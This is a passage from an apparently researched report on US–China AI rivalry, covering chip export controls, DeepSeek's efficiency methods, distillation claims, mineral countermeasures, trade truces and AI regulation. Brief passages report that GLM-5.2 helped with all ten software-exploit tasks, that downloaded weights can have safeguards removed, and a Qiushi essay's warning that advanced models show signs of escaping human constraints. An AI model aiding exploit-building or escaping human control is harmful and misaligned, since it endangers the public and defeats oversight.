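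American tests can also favour American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. It chooses its own tests, though it says it committed to them before seeing the results. Small details of the set-up can change a score. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt Z.ai supplied. To measure the American models' full ability, CAISI switched off some of their safeguards, so ordinary customers would get weaker results on tasks those safeguards block.

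Caixin Global (2026) puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent. Stanford's figure comes from a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. Leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent gap is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage itself means little because the scale has no natural zero. Voters also tend to ask ordinary questions, which don't reveal much about performance on the hardest tasks.

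### How Chinese laboratories save computing power

Mixture-of-experts models give the largest saving, because they use only a few of their experts (groups of parameters) for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. In most of its layers, a component called a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so only 37 billion parameters do any work. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

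6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3 processes each token with only some of its parameters, most of which are divided into groups called experts. An ordinary model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would have needed 18 times as many calculations. But the chips still have to store all the parameters and send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. This was difficult on DeepSeek's H800s because the links between them are slow. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and programmed the chips to calculate while they exchanged data.

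Low-precision arithmetic represents numbers with fewer bits. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones and store them in half the memory, but rounding errors can spoil training. DeepSeek reduced these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not force the rest to round to zero. It kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

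DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The model stores a record of every earlier token in a cache. With conventional attention of the same dimensions, DeepSeek-V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. DeepSeek compresses these to 576, which makes the cache 57 times smaller. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 100,000-token document takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

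DeepSeek's later models also avoid reading the whole cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's mixture-of-experts design with minor changes and adds two kinds of compressed attention for texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's latest technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that goes further by sharing one cache among several layers. The cache stores its main entries as 4-bit numbers, and a quick search picks out the entries that each new token needs. The model has 552 billion main parameters, plus 196 billion in a lookup table that needs little calculation. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. At two operations per parameter, and not counting attention, reading takes about a fifth as much calculation per token as in V3, and writing takes less than half.

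Fortune (2026) suggests that the export controls may have helped Chinese companies by forcing them to become more efficient. The timing is consistent with this, since DeepSeek published its main methods in 2024, after the controls began. But a small company paying for its own chips would have wanted to save money even without the controls, and Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier. American laboratories can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips, so efficient methods make up for a shortage only until competitors adopt them.

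### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In January 2025 many newspapers reported that DeepSeek had built a leading model for less than $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3:

2.788 million H800 hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so training took about 57 days. The main training stage took 2.66 million chip-hours, which means that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the number of hours is believable.

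DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's total budget therefore makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

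A fairer comparison uses models that took similar amounts of calculation to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴. The two have almost the same score (139.3 and 139.6), though DeepSeek reached that level in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released its model.

### Distillation

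American companies say that part of the Chinese laboratories' efficiency comes from a form of copying called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, without having to find good answers by trial and error. Laboratories often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models.

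In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained some.

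Sixteen million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used for V3's main training. Distillation on this scale could not replace that stage, but it could contribute much more to post-training, in which a developer teaches a model that has completed its main training to reason, write programs or follow instructions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such stage of R1. Moonshot's alleged exchanges would have been enough for several sets of that size, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 would not have been enough for one.

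Interconnects argues that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training on practice tasks that a computer can mark. Copied answers can't supply those tasks or the systems for running them, though Chinese laboratories may be buying the same tasks that American ones use. But scaling01 points out that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since August–October 2025, despite being developed with less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could training towards the tests or the fact that following others is easier than going first.

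Anthropic supports strict export controls and competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and outsiders can't check its account records. Even so, its figures are specific, and laboratories short of chips are unlikely to ignore such a cheap source of training data. Distillation has probably shortened Chinese models' lag without accounting for most of their capabilities.

### Signs of a shortage

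Chinese executives have complained about chip shortages for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that his team used most of its computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He saw at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Executives may find it convenient to blame Washington. Tencent's statement is better evidence than most because the company was explaining a figure in its accounts.

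Laboratories have also rationed their services. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power left it very little capacity to serve the model, according to Gizchina. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reported that new clusters of Huawei chips should ease the shortage later in the year. In September, DeepSeek replaced V4 Pro with V4.1-Flash, which is much smaller and cheaper to run. Bajarin's *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi subscriptions after K3's release because its servers were near capacity. American companies also limit access to popular models, so a pause like Moonshot's shows that demand exceeded supply, but not that export controls were the cause.

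DeepSeek's planned successor to R1 is the clearest case of a delayed model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the attempt ran into repeated technical failures. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. Its next major release, V4, came 16 months after V3.

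Huawei's chips have become more useful since then. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all the parameters of DeepSeek's largest model. This was post-training, which needs far less computation than training a model from scratch. Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training from scratch, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

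DeepSeek is now helping Huawei with the software for its Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as an exchange in which DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot buy elsewhere and Huawei gets a leading laboratory to prove and improve its chips. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. In December, it published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

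A harder test is due in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its V5 model, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources cited by a Chinese financial newspaper. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

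### Did the export controls cause the gap?

China might have trailed the United States even without export controls. OpenAI had a head start, American companies have far more money, and followers almost by definition reach each advance later. The controls widened the gap only if several other things are also true.

Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought many more chips if they had been allowed to, judging by how much Nvidia hardware they tried to order in 2026. They would still have bought fewer than American companies, because even Alibaba plans to invest only about a ninth as much a year as the average large American cloud company.

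Even without American export controls, Chinese companies would have needed their own government to let the chips in. Beijing allowed imports until 2025, but in 2026 it held back H200s that Washington had approved. The 2026 shortage was therefore partly Beijing's choice, although Beijing might have been less determined to replace Nvidia if the United States had never restricted sales.

Finally, the extra chips would need to have produced better models. More computing power generally helps, but it doesn't guarantee that. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower (147.4 against 150.0).

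Training figures give a rough idea of how much the shortage matters. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released a few weeks later. That is a ratio of 4.4. Since the computing power of leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, Alibaba was about a year behind in computing power:

ln 4.4 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.03 years

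But Qwen3-Max performed as well as American models had five to six months earlier. If these estimates are about right, efficiency, distillation and the advantages of following American laboratories made up for half of the shortage. The estimates also suggest that Chinese models would have been closer to American ones with more chips, because Chinese laboratories could have used the same methods on larger training runs.

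Export controls take a long time to affect Chinese models, so they may have had an effect even though the lag did not grow steadily as the United States tightened them. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and it used them to train a model that came out 14 months later. A chip remains useful for several years, and a laboratory needs months to install it, train a model and prepare the release. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first model that a company said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024.

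Chinese companies also kept finding other sources of American chips, especially by renting them abroad. The models of 2025 and 2026 therefore show what Chinese laboratories can do with limited and expensive access to American hardware, but offer little evidence of how the laboratories would manage without it.

The November 2026 limits on rentals will be a better test of the controls. Existing large customers have until February 2027, so the first models to feel the full effect will probably appear in late 2027 or in 2028. If the lag grows while Chinese laboratories are still trying to get Nvidia chips, the controls will be the most likely cause. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascends and stays within six months of the American leaders, the case for the controls will be much weaker. The lag could also grow because American companies are using their own models to speed up the development of the next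 ones, as CFR points out.

On present evidence, the controls have probably set Chinese laboratories back some months by making their training runs smaller and leaving them less computing power for experiments, but nobody has measured the delay.

### Who uses Chinese models

Many users don't need the best model, and Chinese companies compete well on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. GLM-5.2 programs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

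Open weights also let Chinese laboratories reach customers despite the chip shortage. An American company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own Nvidia servers uses none of Z.ai's computing power, and it can keep the model whatever either government does later. Open weights became more attractive in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. But a customer that runs the model itself may pay the laboratory nothing. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, although it has grown quickly since.

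On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended banning them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to produce more open models.

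The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends requests to a service in China, the operator can read them. Running the model on its own servers lets the company keep its data there, so the remaining risk is the model's behaviour. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, none of the publicly known attacks took control of the model when it worked as an agent. But it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved helping to build software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. A ban on federal use would do little to prevent such misuse, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

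The export controls limit computing power, and a cheap model can sell well even if it is six months behind, so the popularity of Chinese models does not show that the controls have failed. Their popularity does weaken the hope that a hardware lead alone will keep the world's developers on American AI.

### Do the controls reach the Chinese armed forces?

The best public evidence on whether the controls keep American chips out of China's armed forces comes from procurement records, in which military units and their suppliers describe what they want to buy. In 2022, before the first broad controls, CSET researchers looked at purchases from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies.

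Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had kept buying A100 and H100 chips despite the export controls, usually a few at a time. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university on the Entity List because of its military links, bought six A100s in May 2023. Export limits can make it hard to assemble ten thousand chips, but dealers can still fill small orders.

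Listing the Chinese military's suppliers one by one is also difficult. In 2025 CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the military had published in 2023 and 2024. About three quarters of the 338 suppliers that won more than one contract reported no state ownership, and many were young companies that American officials would have had little reason to watch.

The armed forces can also use civilian models. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. A military unit can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on very few chips. At half a byte each, its 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes, which would fit on two servers with eight H20s each. Export controls cannot keep so few chips out of China, and Huawei's chips would also work.

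The export controls affect the Chinese military mostly through civilian laboratories. If a chip shortage leaves DeepSeek's best model six months behind an American one, a military unit that uses it has the same disadvantage. The effect could be larger for work that needs thousands of chips at once, such as training large models on secret data or running huge simulations. Public tenders contain little about such projects, because China's armed forces do not advertise their most sensitive purchases.

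## China's countermeasures on minerals, technology and trade

China has answered the American export controls with controls of its own. It produces or refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which American companies need for certain chips, motors, fibre-optic cables and weapons. A trade truce has suspended some of the harshest restrictions on both sides since November 2025 and now runs until 10 January 2027.

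### Why China can cut off minerals

China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. Its share of germanium is less certain. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) puts it at about 60 per cent of world output, while S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026) puts China's share of refining capacity at more than 90 per cent.

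Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China's share of production grows at each step towards a finished product. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) reports that China mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes produced in 2025, or 69 per cent. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* puts China's share at 91 per cent for refining and 94 per cent for sintered neodymium magnets, the main high-strength type.

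These shares owe more to cost than to geology. China has only about half of the world's known rare earth reserves. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 parts per million, and refineries can recover it while they process the ore. American companies use about 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year:

19,000 kg ÷ 0.00005 = 380 million kg of bauxite

If refineries recovered all the gallium, 380,000 tonnes of ore would be enough, which is less than a thousandth of what the world mines in a year. Few refineries outside China do this, because Chinese gallium has been so cheap.

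The logic die of an AI chip is made of silicon and does not depend on gallium. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips for jobs that silicon does badly, such as producing laser light, amplifying radio signals and handling high voltages. Data centres use these lasers to send data along optical fibres, and armed forces use gallium chips in radar. Germanium in the core of the fibres helps keep the light from escaping. Chipmakers also use a germanium gas to make some transistors.

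Neodymium makes strong magnets for electric motors, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep those magnets working at high temperatures. Lithography machines use magnetic motors to position silicon wafers to within a few nanometres. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the inside of etching machines from the corrosive gases that cut circuits, and protects jet engines from heat.

### Gallium and germanium

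From 1 August 2023, Chinese companies needed a licence to export gallium or germanium and had to identify the final user. Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines took effect that summer. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its limits on high-bandwidth memory, China banned all sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban also covered re-exports through other countries, according to S&P Global.

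The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Germanium rose more in Europe, from an average of $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, with a peak of $5,380 that October, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). Inside China, the price of germanium had fallen to $2,041 by August 2025, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce*. The gap suggests that China's controls, not a worldwide shortage, caused the high prices abroad.

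China's December 2024 export ban hardly moved European prices in its first days. A trader quoted in Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* said China had "just officialized something that they were already doing". Licensing had been cutting supply for more than a year. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7,520 kilograms in the same months of 2025.

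Kumar and Kotasthane judge that the policy failed, because American industry did not use less of either metal. Their evidence for gallium is good. Reported American consumption rose from 17,800 kilograms in 2023 to an estimated 19,000 in 2025, and gallium imports more than doubled in the year of the ban. Importers paid an average of $580 a kilogram in 2025, up from $365 in 2023, but this added only about $5 million to the bill for 25,000 kilograms.

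But their claim that the United States diversified away from China is doubtful. Canada and Japan each sold the country more gallium metal than China did between 2021 and 2024, yet primary producers outside China together made only about 9,000 kilograms in 2025. Most of the 25,000 kilograms that American companies imported must therefore have come from Chinese gallium, old stocks or recycled scrap, whichever country sold it.

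The evidence for germanium is weaker still, because nobody publishes figures for American consumption. Kumar and Kotasthane infer that consumption held up, partly because imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55 per cent in 2025. Tolcin attributes that rise to buyers ordering early in case of tariffs on Canada. Imports of the metal fell by two thirds, and total net imports fell by about a quarter. Stockpiles and recycling may have made up the difference, but this can't be confirmed from the figures.

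### Rare earths

China's rare earth controls did more damage. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan warned that they might have to stop production, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, by the American think tank CSIS. The Trump administration quickly negotiated a 90-day truce to restart shipments.

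Yttrium shows how tightly China could restrict a single material. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of it in the eight months before the controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months to December 2025, a fall of 95 per cent. Jet engine makers rationed their supplies. China continued to export magnets, but shipments to the United States were 22 per cent lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. In November 2025, after China eased its restrictions, magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while American imports fell by 11 per cent.

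On 9 October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export control list and claimed control over foreign-made goods containing Chinese material, as the United States does for goods made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. The commerce ministry set the threshold at 0.1 per cent of a product's value, so a Dutch company shipping a lithography machine to Taiwan could have needed a licence from Beijing because of the magnets inside it. The ministry also said it would review case by case any export for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

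The October rules came ten days after an American escalation, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. That rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which would have immediately put thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under American restrictions.

### Pressure on foreign chip companies

China has also acted against American chip companies that sell in its market. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, a memory manufacturer. Its competition authority began investigating Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the United States introduced new export limits on memory, and Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, in October 2025. These cases fit a wider effort to steer Chinese customers towards domestic chips, which also explains why Beijing has discouraged purchases from Nvidia.

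China caused more immediate harm in the case of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and is owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions in the autumn of 2025, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory. Carmakers around the world began to run short of the chips, which are cheap but necessary to finish a car.

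### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend most of these measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American version of the terms.

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October 2025 rare earth rules for a year | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year |
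| Suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 November 2026 | Kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 | Cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points |
| Withdrew its measures against shipping companies | Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping for a year |

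China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028, to let Nexperia's exports resume and to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

The White House said that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium and other minerals, but it overstated the deal by calling this the "de facto removal" of every control since 2023. Johnston found that the April 2025 controls remained in effect, although China had begun to give general licences to selected exporters. China also still required licences for gallium and germanium exports. It can therefore still slow deliveries to a particular buyer without breaking the truce, and yttrium shipments did not begin to recover until March 2026.

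### Three summits in 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for two of Trump's main tariffs on Chinese goods. This removed some of the tariffs Washington had been offering to hold back. The administration opened new trade investigations that could lead to replacement tariffs, and China responded with its own investigations, as Huld (2026) describes in *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

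When the leaders met in Beijing in May, they created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and, according to the Americans, at least $17 billion of farm products a year besides soybeans. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) also reported that China had promised to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but the Chinese commerce ministry's statement did not mention minerals.

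At their September summit in Washington, the US and China extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to import American coal, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", but complained that China was falling short on farm purchases other than soybeans (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The summit brought no progress on minerals, Fulco reported in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

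Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that did not settle the disputes over chips. Trump asked China to buy more farm products, which a consultant told Ng was an easier subject than AI and export controls.

China has enacted its side of the extension in two steps. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Later that month it extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). As of early December, the older licence requirements still apply, and the harshest Chinese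 measures will return in January unless Beijing acts again. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before then, at the December G20 summit in Miami.

### Have chip controls become a bargaining chip?

American officials long insisted that export controls were a national security matter and not negotiable. The Trump administration abandoned that position in 2025. In late May BIS told the makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to speed up rare earth licences. When the administration allowed H20 sales again that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that they were part of the deal with China over magnets. In Busan the administration then included an export control, the affiliates rule, in a published trade agreement. CSIS concludes that rare earths have "repeatedly restrained" Washington's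 use of its economic weapons.

Other evidence suggests the trading has limits. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls in Beijing in May. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) confirms that neither government's statement mentioned them, though omission from a public statement is weak evidence about private talks. The H200 approval also makes little sense as a concession Beijing had bargained for, since it then kept most of the chips out. In 2025, China asked for relief from the memory controls and did not get it.

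November 2026 offers the best test so far of whether Washington would give up new chip controls to protect the truce. BIS released its limits on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting and moved to blacklist Megaspeed four days after it. China did not object to either step strongly enough to end the truce, and it still extended its pause on the gallium ban.

The rental rule still leaves room for a bargain. Existing large customers have until 17 February, five weeks after the truce expires, to get a licence, and BIS will decide each case separately. The administration could therefore be generous or strict depending on how the talks go. Bessent, who leads those talks, also heads one of the two bodies to which BIS attributed the rule's text.

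Washington has traded away some minor controls, including a software rule that lasted weeks, the extension of a blacklist and limits on a weakened chip, but not its limits on Nvidia's best chips, advanced memory or chipmaking machines. China's countermeasures may have a larger effect on controls that officials delay or never write. Trump gave the clearest admission of this when he defended Lutnick over the slow listing of Megaspeed, saying Lutnick was being careful not to upset China.

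Critics of trading away export controls point out that a chip which threatens American security does not become safer because China sells more magnets. But the armed forces also need magnets and jet engines, and a control that deprives them of either could leave the country less secure overall. Whether it does depends on how much military harm the particular chip would do, which American officials have rarely tried to state in public. When officials trade away a control soon after calling it essential, allies such as the Netherlands also have less reason to accept losses to support it.

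### Controls on exporting AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI technology, a field in which it had mostly been the target of such restrictions. Its draft catalogue adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to the state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, government or critical infrastructure. The draft also lists methods for designing AI chips that join or stack several dies.

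Under the draft, Chinese companies would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad. They could still sell access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports and for Chinese companies' own data centres overseas (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). An American start-up that has downloaded GLM-5.2 could therefore keep using it.

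The commerce ministry gives misuse as one reason for the revision, especially misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. It calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The controls would do little harm to the United States, because American companies have better models and use Chinese ones mainly to save money. They would do more to stop Chinese start-ups from moving their technology abroad, and they would give Beijing a legal means to keep future models in China. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

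Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final list appears, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

### How long the leverage can last

Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish between depending on a supplier because it is cheap and depending on one because nobody else knows how to make the product. High prices end the first kind of dependence by making other suppliers profitable, but they do little about the second. They put gallium and germanium in the first group and advanced lithography in the second. If they are right, American controls on lithography should stay effective for longer than Chinese controls on these two metals.

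Their classification fits gallium well. Producers outside China can make about 120,000 kilograms a year, six times American consumption, though most of that capacity is idle. Companies have announced more projects in countries including Australia, Canada and Greece. For germanium, the US government is paying a company in Utah $18.1 million to increase its refining capacity sevenfold, to 20 tonnes a year (Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications*, 2026). That is close to recent American net imports, although the refinery will still need raw material.

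China can slow these projects by selling cheaply again. S&P Global estimates that refineries will need a price of $2,100 to $2,300 a kilogram in 2028 to sustain current and planned germanium capacity. If the price returned to its 2023 level, they would lose at least $700 on every kilogram. Private investors know this, so new plants depend on governments willing to guarantee a price.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The market price averaged $69 in 2025. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare earth supply, and expects the contracts with MP Materials and the Australian producer Lynas to meet much of the military's needs by the end of the decade. It is less confident that civilian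 industry's needs will be met, especially for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium.

Rare earths do not fit neatly into either of Kumar and Kotasthane's groups. Cost explains much of China's dominance, but separating such similar metals also takes experience, and China has banned exports of the processing technology since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. No company outside China produced commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide until Lynas did in May 2025. Japan began investing in alternatives in 2011, after China restricted supplies to it, but still relies on China for about 70 per cent of its rare earth supply chain.

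American money is arriving faster than Japan's did, but mines and separation plants take years to build. China will probably keep substantial leverage over American carmakers and other civilian manufacturers into the 2030s, even if the American armed forces secure their own supply sooner. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines to make much difference before the 2030s either, so each government can seriously harm the other's industry for the rest of this decade.

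## What the two governments say about regulating AI, and what they have agreed

China and the United States restrict each other's access to chips and minerals, but both say AI needs safeguards. In September 2026 both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. American officials have since reported two more agreements, on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in major military action, but China's account of the same meeting mentions neither.

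### China's rules and proposals

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must make sure the answers uphold "core socialist values" and do not encourage people to overthrow the state. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator.

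A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company has to test. It lists 31 risks, beginning with political content and continuing through discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The standard also tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for these.

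Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Providers must put a hidden mark in the file's metadata, and must add a visible or audible label where the public might mistake the content for something real.

These rules cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt a laboratory that trains a model without releasing it, so they would not apply to a dangerous model still in testing. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft of a broader AI law on its plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal testing, but the commission has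 so far announced only an intention.

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials and researchers to talk about the danger, though it does not bind any regulator.

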